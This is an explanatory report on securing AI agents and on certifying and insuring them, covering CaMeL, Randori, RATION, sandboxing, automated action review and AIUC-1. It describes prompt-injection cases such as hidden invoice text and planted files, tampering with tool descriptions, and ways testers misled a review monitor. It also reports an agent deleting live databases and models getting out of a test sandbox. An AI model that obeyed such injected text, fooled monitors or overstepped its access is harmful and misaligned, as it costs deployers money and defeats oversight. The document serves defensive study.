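Suppose a clerk asks the agent to pay today's invoice from Acme. One model, the planner, receives only the clerk's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that finds the email containing the invoice, extracts the amount and the account number, and sends the payment. A second model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and returns the two values. Separate software runs the program and labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, this software checks the labels against the company's policies, one of which might forbid payments to an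 account number taken from an email.

Text hidden in the invoice can't add a step to the program, because the planner never sees it, but it can still make the second model return a thief's account number. The label then shows that the number came from an email, so the software refuses the payment. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposal that builds on the design, describes the labels as dealing with attacks on data and the separation of the two models as dealing with attacks on the plan.

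CaMeL's developers tested it on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted attacks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as far better security than earlier defences, with a fairly modest drop in completed tasks. In later tests, the size of that drop depended heavily on which parts of CaMeL were switched on.

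Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks with two models. Without the policy checks, the agent completed 67% of the tasks with one model and 71% with the other. With the checks, it completed 37.5% with either. CaMeL's separation of the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted data had already stopped most attacks, since only five of 622 succeeded without the checks, and the checks stopped the rest. A company could leave the checks off if it only wants successful attacks to be rare, but to cap its losses it has to use them and accept that the agent will complete fewer tasks.

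That loss of usefulness can be too great. If the invoice agent did 45% less work, it would save about $275,000 a year instead of $500,000. That is less than the $299,500 it was worth in the earlier example with a clerk approving every payment, so the company would do better to keep the clerk.

Garby and colleagues also found errors in how CaMeL's software applies its labels. For example, a program can reveal a secret by skipping a step, but the software doesn't label a step that never ran. They built an alternative called Randori on a small programming language and used the proof checker Lean to prove that its labels work. Roughly, the theorem shows that secret or untrusted data can't affect results it isn't allowed to influence, though it may still affect whether the program finishes.

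With its checks always on, Randori completed 65% to 75% of the banking tasks, depending on the model. It tests its program for each task on made-up data until the program works, so it can correct mistakes before it reads any outside text. Its planner can also declare in advance that a sensitive action may use a particular piece of outside data, which is necessary if the user wants to pay a bill saved in a file. When Garby and colleagues disallowed these declarations, the two models they retested completed 54% and 62.5% of the tasks. There were only 16 tasks, so each percentage is uncertain by about 20 points either way.

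Attacks on Randori succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had told the agent to pay whatever bill a file contained, and the attacker had replaced the file. No label can distinguish a false bill from a real one, and this case was already outside the attacks CaMeL was designed to prevent.

CaMeL lowers the task success rate less for stronger models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it without policy checks on 112 professional tasks in which one agent delegates to four others. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

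They also found that CaMeL's guarantee fails when agents delegate. An agent can paste text from outside into the request it sends to a second agent, whose planner then treats that text as a trusted instruction. Their extension, multi-CaMeL, sends outside data through a separate channel that the second planner can't see. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, it cut the share of successful attacks from 0.2% to zero. It lowered scores on the professional tasks by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

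### Rules that ordinary code can check

Many business rules can be enforced more simply, with ordinary code in the agent's tools. For example, an airline may have a rule that nobody can cancel a booking after the flight has departed. Developers often put such a rule in the agent's prompt and rely on the model to follow it, but they could put it in the cancellation tool instead. When the agent tries to cancel a booking, a few lines of code look up the flight and, if it has departed, refuse the request and tell the agent why.

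Hong, She and colleagues (2026) call such checks symbolic guardrails in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*. They reviewed 80 benchmarks for the security and safety of agents and found that 61% gave the agent no security or safety requirements. Another 24% set only broad goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe", without defining them. Only seven of the 80 contained rules precise enough to verify. Researchers have therefore mostly tested whether agents meet an unstated standard of good behaviour, which is little help to a company that needs to rule out a particular action.

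Hong and colleagues then examined 126 requirements for three agents: an airline assistant, a voice assistant for cars and an assistant for medical records. Code could enforce 93 of them (74%), and 88 of those needed only simple checks, such as comparing the customer's identity with the name on the ticket. The medical rules are weaker evidence because language models wrote them.

The same researchers ran the agents with and without the checks.

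| Agent and model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, without checks | Tasks completed without checks | Tasks completed with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the checks, no run broke these rules, because the code rejects any action that would. More interestingly, the agent also completed more tasks, though the airline differences are small enough to be chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that when a check refuses an action and explains why, the agent can try something else instead of finishing with the wrong result.

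These checks avoid the capability-control trade-off because they block only actions that the business never wanted. A rule against paying new suppliers would block payments the business wants to make, even if the rule were easy to enforce in code.

Code also can't enforce every rule. The airline's agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and deciding what counts as asking takes judgement. Hong and colleagues mention a cruder rule that blocks compensation until the customer types the word "compensation". A passenger who asks for "some money back" would then get nothing, so the stricter control makes the agent less useful. Precise rules are much easier to write for an agent with a narrow job. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents had verifiable rules that applied across tasks.

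### RATION: limiting the risk that builds up during a task

A check on each action can miss damage that builds up over many actions. For example, an agent with permission to restart a service can keep it offline by restarting it repeatedly. In *RATION*, Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the AI search company Perplexity, propose a system that also counts what an agent has done so far.

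Before a task starts, a language model extracts any limits in the user's request, such as a named recipient, a maximum of $200 per transfer or a maximum of three emails. It also matches the request to a category of similar past tasks. Records of those tasks supply a list of permitted tools and thresholds for the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change something, and the amount of text the model processes. By default, each threshold is set at the level that 95% of the past tasks stayed under.

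Ordinary code checks every tool call the agent proposes. It blocks any call that breaks one of the user's limits or uses a tool that isn't on the approved list. If a call would exceed a threshold, the code holds it, prompts the agent to reconsider and raises that threshold by 50%.

Du and colleagues compared RATION with 13 other defences, including CaMeL, on four benchmarks. The table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, followed by the share of attacks that succeeded.

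| Benchmark | No defence | CaMeL | RATION |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 86.0% / 62.5% | 42.5% / 0.2% | 83.6% / 0.0% |
| AgentDyn | 68.3% / 53.7% | 0.0% / 0.2% | 63.3% / 1.4% |
| ASB | 77.8% / 46.8% | 44.8% / 19.0% | 80.0% / 0.0% |
| DTap | 80.7% / 38.7% | 68.7% / 28.4% | 80.4% / 16.5% |

CaMeL completed none of the tasks in AgentDyn, which require an agent to change its plan based on what it finds. CaMeL's planner writes its program in advance, so it should do worst on this kind of task. The comparison probably understates CaMeL's performance, because three of the four benchmarks used GPT-4.1, an older model, and CaMeL reduces task completion less with stronger models.

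RATION kept nearly all of the agents' usefulness and stopped most attacks, but it only partly caps losses. Its thresholds rise each time the agent reaches them, so after five warnings a threshold is more than seven times its original level. The thresholds make a long attack less likely to succeed, but they don't rule it out. The user's own limits are firm if the language model extracts them correctly, but they apply to one task at a time. A company that runs hundreds of tasks a day would still need a shared budget like the one Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated.

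Attackers who knew how RATION worked succeeded more often against it. In the telecommunications part of DTap, fixed attacks succeeded 6.4% of the time, while two automated methods that kept refining their attacks reached 12.0% and 15.7%. Most of these attacks tampered with the descriptions of the agent's tools, and restoring the original descriptions before each task cut both rates to 1.2%. RATION also made the models process a third more text in this part of DTap.

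### Whether better models make guarantees unnecessary

These defences all assume that an attacker will sometimes fool the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, Nvidia, several universities and other organisations, makes this a general principle. It proposes that an agent's software treat the model the way an operating system treats the programs it runs. The operating system doesn't trust them, and checks each request they make for a file or a network connection.

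Their main argument is historical. Developers first tried to make image-recognition models resist deceptive inputs, but attackers kept finding ways through, and the same has happened with language models. They also analysed eleven real attacks on products such as ChatGPT, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot. In all eleven, information reached somewhere it should not have, and they argue that established security principles could have prevented such attacks.

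The main reply is that stronger models also break fewer rules. In the airline tests, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of runs with a violation from 52% to 20%, without any new safeguard. Hong and colleagues couldn't classify another 10% of the GPT-5 runs, so the true share may be as high as 30%. A newer model, GPT-5.5, resisted all 949 attacks that Peters-Gill and colleagues tried, without CaMeL or any other added defence. They caution that these were standard attacks, and that in larger tests, attackers who adapt have had some success against every leading model.

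Like the automated check in the earlier invoice example, a better model helps a company that cares about its average losses but not one that needs a firm limit on them. If the model cuts the yearly chance of a successful attack from 1% to 0.1%, the loss at which human approval becomes worthwhile rises from about $20 million to about $200 million. According to Anthropic, more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions, including ones that nobody thought to write down.

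### What a guarantee leaves uncovered

A guarantee covers only what the policy forbids, and the policy may be wrong. If an administrator puts a thief's account on the approved list, the software will allow payments to the thief without violating the policy. Verifying that a formal policy matches what people meant is an unsolved research problem, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*.

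An agent can also do harm with actions that the policy rightly permits. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, runs code in isolation and can connect only to approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to function. An outside researcher showed that a planted file could make the agent upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on that service, even though the isolation worked as designed. Anthropic fixed the problem by rejecting requests that don't carry the session's own credentials, and now treats every function available at an approved address as something an attacker might use.

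The software that enforces a policy can have faults, which makes any limit on losses that depends on it less credible. In Anthropic's experience, long-established isolation tools held up, while a component that its engineers had built failed. In the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, OpenAI's models got out of their isolated test environment through infrastructure it shared with other systems.

Isolation may give security teams a new reason to hesitate. Companies that evaluated Claude Cowork asked why their monitoring software couldn't track the agent's activity. The barrier that contained the agent also blocked the software. Anthropic lets administrators export logs afterwards, but concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

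### How widely companies use these designs

Sandboxing is the most common of these defences. McKerchar wrote in 2026 that most agent products offered it but left it off by default. Some coding tools now turn it on. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, its coding agent, Codex, runs by default in a sandbox with no network access. The code editor Zed also sandboxes its agent's terminal by default.

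CaMeL is much less widely used. McKerchar found that no mainstream agent product had adopted it or a similar design, and that nobody had built a commercially ready version. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society what would do most for AI security. The leaders ranked better permission frameworks for agents third and formal verification (mathematical proof that a system has certain security properties) ninth. Evidently, neither has yet been built at scale. Few of the restrictions that companies reported in surveys can therefore reflect experience with CaMeL, and most of those companies have had no chance to find out whether a formal guarantee would change their minds.

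### Whether teams grant more autonomy afterwards

The most useful before-and-after figures are for coding agents and come from the companies that make them. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut Claude Code's requests for permission by 84% in internal use. Claude Code previously asked before running most commands. Inside the sandbox, it can run them without asking because it can't change files outside the project or connect to unapproved servers.

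Cursor, another coding tool, had a smaller gain. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) reports that Cursor's sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, and that a third of requests on supported systems run in the sandbox. The sandbox made the agents less effective at first because they kept retrying blocked commands. They recovered once Cursor changed its error messages to name the restriction responsible.

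These teams let their agents ask for permission less often, but restricted which files and servers they can reach without asking. Developers seem to accept this trade-off readily, probably because most programming happens within one project folder. A sandbox would help the invoice agent less, since its job is to send money out of the company.

OpenAI went further by automating the approvals. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that decides whether Codex may take an action outside its sandbox. In a sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would all have interrupted someone under the old system. The reviewer approved 713 of them and rejected seven. After four of the rejections Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask a person.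 According to OpenAI's documentation, the reviewer replaces the human approver and gives Codex no new permissions.

The reviewer makes a bad action less likely but doesn't cap the loss. It caught 99.3% of simulated attempts to steal data or run hostile code, and 90.3% of cases where the agent overreached on its own. Testers also found ways to mislead it, and Trębacz and colleagues don't expect such reviewers ever to provide a firm guarantee. Even so, by April 2026 this mode accounted for most of the work that OpenAI's staff gave to the Codex desktop app, measured by the text processed.

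If those employees had previously approved each action themselves, they gave their agents more autonomy without getting a new limit on losses. That would favour the capability-control trade-off as the explanation for their earlier caution. But some employees may have switched to the reviewed mode from Codex's mode with no approvals and no sandbox, which would have reduced their agents' autonomy. OpenAI didn't report how many switched from each mode.

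Anthropic gives a more direct account of how it widened its own agents' access. It says that a year earlier it would have rejected "out of hand" the idea of giving Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, but such access is now routine. It credits better training and safeguards with making failures less likely, and adds that not using agents means giving up more as they take on more work. Anthropic widened access even as the damage an agent could do grew, which is hard to reconcile with the view that companies wait for a ceiling on losses. However, it knows its own models far better than most deployers do and can probably estimate what an internal outage would cost. It did hold Claude Mythos Preview back from general release in April 2026 because it judged the potential damage too great.

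## Certification, standards and insurance: whether they change the decision to deploy

Most deployers know far less about their agents than Anthropic knows about its own, so they rely on outsiders. A certificate provides evidence about an agent's risk, a standard gives the deployer's managers a defence against blame, and insurance pays part of the loss if something goes wrong.

### What each instrument changes

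In the earlier example, a large company's invoice agent saves $500,000 a year with full autonomy and $300,000 with a clerk's approval. Suppose an attack on the autonomous agent would cost $40 million. If the yearly chance of an attack is 1%, full autonomy is worth only $100,000 a year on average, so the company does better with approval. If the company lowers its estimate to 0.2% because the agent is certified, full autonomy is worth $420,000, and the company drops the approval step. But certification doesn't reduce the size of the loss, so a company that couldn't survive losing $40 million would probably keep the clerk.

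A standard is a published set of practices, and following one can protect a manager even if it doesn't prevent a loss. Courts may come to treat the guidance CAISI is working on as a benchmark for reasonable care. In the earlier example, full autonomy raised the manager's bonus by $2,000, but the added risk of losing the job cost $3,000 on average. If following a recognised standard halved the chance of dismissal after an attack, that cost would fall to $1,500 and the manager would choose full autonomy, even though the agent would be no safer.

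Insurance limits how much of a loss the company bears. In the same example, a policy that capped the company's share of any loss at $1 million was enough to make a cautious company prefer full autonomy to approval. Sellers often combine standards, certification and insurance. A certificate attests that an agent meets a standard, and an insurer may cover only agents that hold the certificate.

### How AIUC-1 works

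AIUC-1, which AIUC launched in 2025, combines a standard, a certificate and access to insurance. It has more than 50 controls in six areas: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* contrasts it with SOC 2 and ISO 42001, older schemes that don't test whether a particular agent resists prompt injection. SOC 2, a widely used audit report, covers a service company's general controls, and ISO 42001, an international standard, covers how an organisation manages AI.

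To get the certificate, a vendor hires an accredited auditor, who reviews the agent's code, configuration and logs. AIUC then runs technical tests, including thousands of hostile prompts, and decides whether to issue the certificate, according to Sensiba (2026), one of the accredited auditors. TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1* adds that AI helps run and analyse the tests, but people make the final check. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter and requires a new audit every year.

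ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices and agents that talk to customers by phone, was the first company to get insurance through the scheme. Its agents went through more than 5,000 simulations modelled on documented failures, including hallucinations and prompt injection, according to AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026). Insurers used the results to judge the risk, and the policy can cover what the agents do for ElevenLabs' customers.

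Even if an agent resisted 5,000 attacks that were a fair sample of real ones, the true success rate of such attacks could still be as high as about 0.06% per attempt, and a real attacker can keep trying. Only some of AIUC's tests are attacks, so the uncertainty about prompt injection is larger still. Such tests can expose a weak agent, but they can't establish the 0.2% yearly chance in the example above.

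The certificate's other holders include Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI agents to audit firms, and KPMG, the first of the Big Four accounting firms to have AI certified under the scheme. Many holders sell their agents to other companies, so the certificate covers the product before the customer connects it to anything. If a customer's accounts department then gives the agent access to the company's bank account, the agent can do things that the testers may never have examined. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what to submit.

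### A company that sets the standard, certifies and insures

AIUC writes the framework, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that the certificates make possible. When a vendor fails certification, AIUC loses a customer for the certificate and perhaps for the insurance. Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and the agencies gave inflated ratings.

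AIUC's founders reply that selling insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC itself would lose money if the agents it certified caused losses. Rating agencies, by contrast, didn't have to repay investors when a bond they had rated highly defaulted. But this argument is weaker if other companies pay most of the claims, and AIUC said that "leading insurers", which it didn't name, offered the ElevenLabs policy. Claims also arrive months or years after the certificate fee, and a young company that needs to grow may care more about the fee.

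In *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025), AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, says that independent bodies, not Toyota, crash-test Toyota's cars. The comparison supports separating the tester from the manufacturer, as AIUC-1 does. But insurers pay for the best-known non-government crash tests in the United States, while AIUC collects money from the companies whose products it judges.

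Outside auditors add some independence. Schellman, the first outside auditor, gathers evidence and writes the report, while AIUC runs the technical tests and makes the final decision (Schellman, 2026). BSI, the British standards body, audits companies' operational controls for the scheme, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. But the vendor chooses its auditor, and a strict auditor may lose the next contract to a lenient one. The group of companies involved is also small. AIUC has certified Fieldguide's agents, and Fieldguide's platform supports AIUC-1 audits, according to AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani.

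In October 2026 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which governs SOC 2, joined AIUC in offering a certification. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. As an established professional body, the AICPA could give the scheme outside authority it has lacked. In November, however, Sensiba still described AIUC as the accrediting body. AIUC could show how strict its judgements are by publishing how many agents fail and how often certified agents lead to claims.

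### What the policies on sale cover

Some insurers now sell policies that name AI explicitly. Armilla, which arranges cover for underwriters at Lloyd's of London, offers up to $25 million in total per company and $5 million per model, according to Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance*. The policy covers claims over false outputs, agents' mistakes, data leaks that involve no break-in and damage to other people's property. It also covers the costs of some regulatory investigations.

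Most of this insurance covers claims by third parties. If a planted invoice makthe agent send $2 million to a thief, the company loses its own money, and none of Armilla's listed categories clearly covers that loss. Cover can also depend on how the policy defines a failure. In one of Armilla's illustrations, a purchasing agent falls below an accuracy level set in the policy and sends clients' orders to the wrong suppliers. One hijacked payment among 10,000 would barely change an accuracy figure, so a company worried about attacks would need a policy that defines failure differently.

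Prices are harder to find than coverage limits. Armilla doesn't advertise a standard rate and prices each system after a technical review. Corporate insurance buyers surveyed by Jia and colleagues were willing to pay 10% to 20% more in total premiums to cover generative AI, according to Carrier Management (2025). Even at 20%, the $150,000 policy in the earlier example would be within that range only for a company that already spends at least $750,000 a year on insurance.

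An ordinary cyber policy may also pay. Leading cyber insurers have added wording that confirms cover when AI causes a security failure, but they often set a much lower limit for such claims. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) gives the example of a company with $5 million of cyber cover but only $500,000 for an AI claim. Some policies exclude events in which one AI failure affects many customers at once.

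A cyber policy may not pay if nobody broke in, because many policies require unauthorised access or some other specific security event. An AI agent can do damage with access it already has, as when a coding agent at the software company PocketOS deleted live databases and their backups in nine seconds in April 2026. Armilla's chief executive, Karthik Ramakrishnan, told Reuters for *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* that the hardest cases are those with no conventional attacker. Armilla has a commercial interest because it sells cover for those cases, but Infosecurity Magazine makes the same point. The more an agent can do with its own valid access, the less likely its actions are to count as an insured event.

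| Loss | Policy that might pay | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sends money to a thief | Crime policy, or cyber policy with fraud cover | Many companies lack the cover, or the limit is low |
| A supplier sues over leaked prices | Cyber or AI liability policy | The insurers may dispute whether there was a break-in |
| The agent deletes the company's own records | Cyber policy | There may be no attacker and no insured event |
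| A customer claims for the agent's mistake | AI liability policy | The loss may exceed the limit for one model |

A deployer can't always rely on its vendor's insurance either. The law firm Honigman warns that a vendor may promise to cover its customers' losses without having insurance to pay for them. The customer's own professional liability policy may not help, because insurers design that cover for companies that sell technology. If an agent attacks another business, the agent operator's cyber policy won't automatically cover the claim, according to Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026).

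Even if the insurer pays everything it owes, the company bears any loss above the policy's limit. In the earlier Pareto example with α = 1, the average loss above any fixed limit is infinite. Current policies are therefore most useful against large but bounded losses. To remove an unbounded risk, a company needs either a policy that caps the company's share of any loss, however large, or safeguards that keep every loss below the policy's limit.

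### The simulation of 300 firms

The most direct comparison of adoption with and without AI insurance comes from a computer simulation by Yuan and colleagues, which followed 300 firms in 11 industries for 300 simulated days. Each firm could buy AI from one of four vendors, and in half of the runs it could also buy insurance. By the end, 84.38% of firms were using AI when insurance was available, compared with 74.97% when it was not. The average number of bankruptcies was 1.33 with insurance available and 4.33 without it.

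The researchers had an agent carry out 68,058 office tasks, such as drafting emails and cleaning up files, in an isolated environment. A program checked the results and converted failures into financial losses. Insured firms paid premiums, and insurers paid part of the firms' eligible losses. The researchers used Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to decide whether each firm would use AI and buy insurance, based on information about its finances, neighbours and earlier losses.

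In the simulation, insurance mainly sped up adoption. The adoption gap between runs with and without insurance averaged 26 to 30 percentage points over the whole period in each pair, but the final gaps were only 5.92, 13.38 and 8.93 points. Most firms that waited without insurance eventually adopted AI. If real companies behaved the same way, insurance would shorten delays more than it prevented refusals.

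There is little reason to assume that real companies would behave like the simulated ones. A language model can repeat the common idea that insurance makes people willing to take risks, even if companies don't act on it. The simulation also had sensitivity to losses built in. Uninsured losses strengthened a firm's memory of harm, paid claims weakened it, and the model used that memory in its next decision. The result shows that insurance can increase adoption if firms react to losses in this way, but a test on real companies would need to establish whether they do.

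Some of the checks on the simulation also confirm rules built into it. For example, Yuan and colleagues reject the hypothesis that firms considered all four vendors, but the software never showed a firm more than three. Other checks are more informative, such as the one testing whether adoption followed the S-shaped curve typical of new technologies. None of the checks shows that a manager with a real budget would make the same choice.

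With only three pairs of runs, a standard 95% confidence interval for the final difference is roughly zero to 19 percentage points. Thirteen firms went bankrupt across the three uninsured runs and four across the three insured runs. More runs would make these estimates more precise, but the simulated firms would be no more realistic. The simulation also held constant the tendency of insured firms to take less care, so it can't test one of the main objections to insurance.

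### Evidence from real buyers

Sellers report that customers now demand assurance. Armilla's *Your AI product passed technical due diligence* says large companies are writing AI insurance into their contracts as a standard condition. Armilla's *Covering AI* says these clauses often require cover of more than 10 million per claim, but doesn't name a currency. If the figure is in dollars, Armilla's own limit of $5 million per model would be too low for many of these clauses.

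A contract clause requiring insurance is better evidence than a survey answer, because a vendor without the cover can lose the sale. But the buyer may then deploy another vendor's agent, in which case assurance would have changed who supplied the agent but not how many agents companies use. Customer testimonials have the same problem. The chief executive of Private AI, which removes personal details from data, says that an Armilla warranty helped speed up sales discussions with large companies. Without the warranty, some of those companies might have bought a rival's product just as quickly.

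Public buyers also seem interested in product certificates. WiredGov describes a workshop on buying AI at which participants saw momentum towards certifying products as well as the organisations behind them. A certificate could spare each buyer from writing its own questionnaire, which would help with the review delays that companies reported to EMA, even if fear of an attack stayed the same.

Companies had already deployed more than three million voice agents on ElevenLabs' platform when AIUC announced the insurance policy in February 2026, so insurance wasn't necessary for deployment on that scale. It may still have helped with the remaining customers, but checking that would require sales figures from before and after the announcement. AIUC also claimed that more than 95% of companies' AI pilots fail to reach deployment, and that legal and security concerns are among the main reasons.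 EMA's survey found a much lower failure rate for agents, with about 30% of pilots paused indefinitely or cancelled.

None of this evidence compares similar buyers with and without assurance. A vendor could make that comparison by offering insurance to a random half of its prospective customers, while keeping the agent's price and safeguards the same for everyone. Researchers would then compare how many customers in each group deployed the agent, how soon they deployed it and what access they gave it. A similar trial could test a certificate by showing it to only some of the buyers.

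Yuan and colleagues cite an experiment in Ghana in which rainfall insurance led farmers to make riskier investments in production. This is evidence that insurance can change behaviour when people fear a large loss. But the effect on companies' decisions to deploy AI agents could be much smaller, because a company can narrow its agent's access, whereas a farmer can't control the rain, and a large company has more reserves than a small farm.

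### Cloud computing

Cloud computing, in which companies rent computers and software over the internet, went through a similar debate. In a 2008 survey by the research firm IDC, about three-quarters of 244 IT executives rated security a significant challenge, a larger share than for any other problem. In 2011 the AICPA introduced SOC 2, which gave cloud providers a common way to report on their security, and the Cloud Security Alliance opened a public registry of providers' controls. According to Eurostat, the share of EU enterprises buying cloud services rose from 19% in 2014 to 45% in 2023.

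Audits probably made cloud services easier to buy, since one auditor's report could replace separate inspections by hundreds of customers, but the growth in cloud use doesn't show that audits removed the barrier to adoption. Internet connections improved over the same period, and software companies moved popular products to the cloud. Amazon had started renting out storage and computing power in 2006, five years before SOC 2 existed. Growing use may also have led to more audits, because providers with more business customers had more people asking for a report.

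The survey results also need careful interpretation, because a technology can spread quickly while security remains a top concern. In Eurostat's 2014 survey, 39% of enterprises that used cloud computing named the risk of a security breach as a factor limiting their use. Among enterprises that didn't use it, the most common obstacle was a lack of knowledge, at 42%. Security is also a leading worry among companies that already use AI agents today.

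The cloud record thus supports the claim that common audits make a risky purchase easier to approve, but it doesn't show how much lower adoption would have been without them. The comparison may also overstate the value of certificates for agents, because a cloud provider's backups and access rules can work the same way for years, while a new model can suddenly change an agent's behaviour. The Cloud Security Alliance now recognises AIUC-1 holders in the registry it built for the cloud, so it may soon be easier to compare the two markets.

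### Online card payments

Since the early 1970s, US law has directly capped consumers' liability for unauthorized use of their credit cards at $50. A person who typed a card number into an unfamiliar website in 1998 could therefore know in advance the most they would lose to fraud. According to the unbounded-risk explanation, companies deploying agents cannot know their maximum loss in advance.

Online shopping grew from about 1% of American retail sales in 2000 to about 16% in 2024. The cap may have made this possible, but it was more than 20 years old when online shopping began, so it can't explain the timing. Faster connections, wider choice and home delivery also encouraged people to shop online. Even with the cap, 75% of internet users in a 2007 Pew Research Center survey disliked sending card or personal details online, although about two-thirds had bought something there. The cap may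 have encouraged people to buy despite their unease, or they may simply have wanted the goods.

A company with an invoice agent is more like the online shop than the shopper. The shop earns the profit from a sale and usually has to return the money if the card was stolen. No law limited a shop's total losses from fraud, yet shops accepted cards because refusing them would have cost more in lost sales. They managed the risk by checking addresses and rejecting suspicious orders, which is a form of narrowing.

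Companies also make bank transfers without the protection that consumers have. Under American commercial law, a company can bear the loss from a fraudulent transfer if its bank followed an agreed and reasonable security procedure. Businesses still pay suppliers electronically, which suggests that companies will use a technology without a loss cap if it is valuable enough and they can control some of the risk, though a cap might still affect their decision.

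Nuclear power is a better example of companies waiting for a limit on their liability. Artzt and deVadoss note in *Agentic AI and the law* that no insurer in the 1950s would provide unlimited cover for a nuclear accident, which led Congress to cap the industry's liability in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. A nuclear accident could cause losses larger than any private company could pay, so the comparison fits agents with access to critical infrastructure much better than agents that pay invoices.

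### Whether certificates reward paperwork

A vendor may learn to pass an audit without making its agent safer. Some AIUC-1 controls on safety and social effects call for judgement, and Zeltser warns that a vendor can satisfy them with documents alone. Similarly, accountants warn in the Journal of Accountancy that promises of "fast and easy" audits threaten the credibility of the older SOC reports.

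A certificate with weak checks can also attract untrustworthy companies. The economist Benjamin Edelman checked websites that displayed privacy seals against independent ratings of trustworthiness. Sites with a seal from TRUSTe, a large certifier, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one, probably because dishonest sites have more to gain from a seal and TRUSTe's checks were too weak to keep them out. Sites with a stricter seal from the Better Business Bureau were slightly more trustworthy than average.

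AIUC's defenders can reply that an agent needs more than good documents to pass, because AIUC-1 includes thousands of technical tests. That is an advantage over a scheme that only reviews policies, but Edelman's results suggest that the certificate's value depends on how many weak agents it excludes. A buyer should give much more weight to a report that lists the attacks, the agent's failures and the repairs than to a logo on the vendor's website.

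### Whether insured companies take less care

Suppose an attack would cost the company $15 million and has a 1% chance of happening each year. The average loss is $150,000 a year, so a safeguard that stops the attack and costs $20,000 a year is worth having. If insurance covers everything above the first $1 million, the company's own average loss falls to $10,000 a year. The company would then save money by skipping the safeguard, and the insurer would pay for most of the damage from an attack.

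The insurer can prevent this by making the safeguard a condition of the policy or by offering a discount. In this case, a discount of just over $10,000 would be enough. Cyber insurers already give discounts of up to 25% for better security, which would be worth $37,500 on a premium of $150,000. This works only if the insurer can check that a safeguard installed in January is still running in March. A certificate that requires repeated tests could help, which is the best argument for linking certification to insurance.

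The history of bank fraud also suggests that whoever pays for losses has a strong reason to prevent them. The security researchers Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore compared American banks, which generally had to refund disputed cash withdrawals, with British banks, whose customers had to prove that the bank was at fault. The American banks suffered less fraud. Moving a loss to an insurer can therefore increase safety if the insurer has more power than the deployer to demand better controls. So far, though, insurers have few claims involving agents, and so little evidence of which controls work.

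### Whether a certificate outlasts the agent it describes

An audit describes an agent at one moment. An attack that failed in February may succeed after the vendor changes the model in April, and attackers may discover a new technique even if the model stays the same. Quarterly tests reduce this problem, but a customer's latest results can still be up to three months old. Zeltser notes that the AIUC-1 certificate reflects only the annual audit, so buyers have to ask for the latest quarterly results separately.

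*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes a digital certificate tied to a single version of an agent. The certificate records what the agent may do, which subjects it may handle, which rules it must obey and how much autonomy it has. A company's systems would check the certificate before the agent goes live, and could approve the agent, approve it with conditions or reject it. Agents with more autonomy would have to pass more tests.

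Tuan and Sanyal describe a case at a Vietnamese bank that shows why such tests can be worthwhile. The bank ran an agent alongside its normal checks to screen new customers against a United Nations sanctions list. The agent handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches because a setting dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. The simulated tests then exposed the fault. Under Vietnamese law, the bank would have been liable for a missed match, even if the vendor had caused it.

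The proposed tests still leave large gaps. To generate them, the researchers gave a language model a structured description of each industry's rules. In a trial with 1,800 test scenarios and 125 legal requirements, this method covered 48.3% of the requirements, compared with 33.1% for tests built around imaginary users. It had no statistically reliable advantage over simply asking the model to write tests. An agent could therefore pass every test without being checked against about half of the requirements. The trial did not measure whether companies with certified agents deployed more of them.

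Tying a certificate to one version also delays safer updates. If a vendor released a safer model every month and certification took six weeks, a company that runs only certified versions would always be using an older model, and might remain open to attacks that the new one resists. Automated tests could shorten the wait, and a company could let an uncertified update prepare payments but not send them until the tests are complete.
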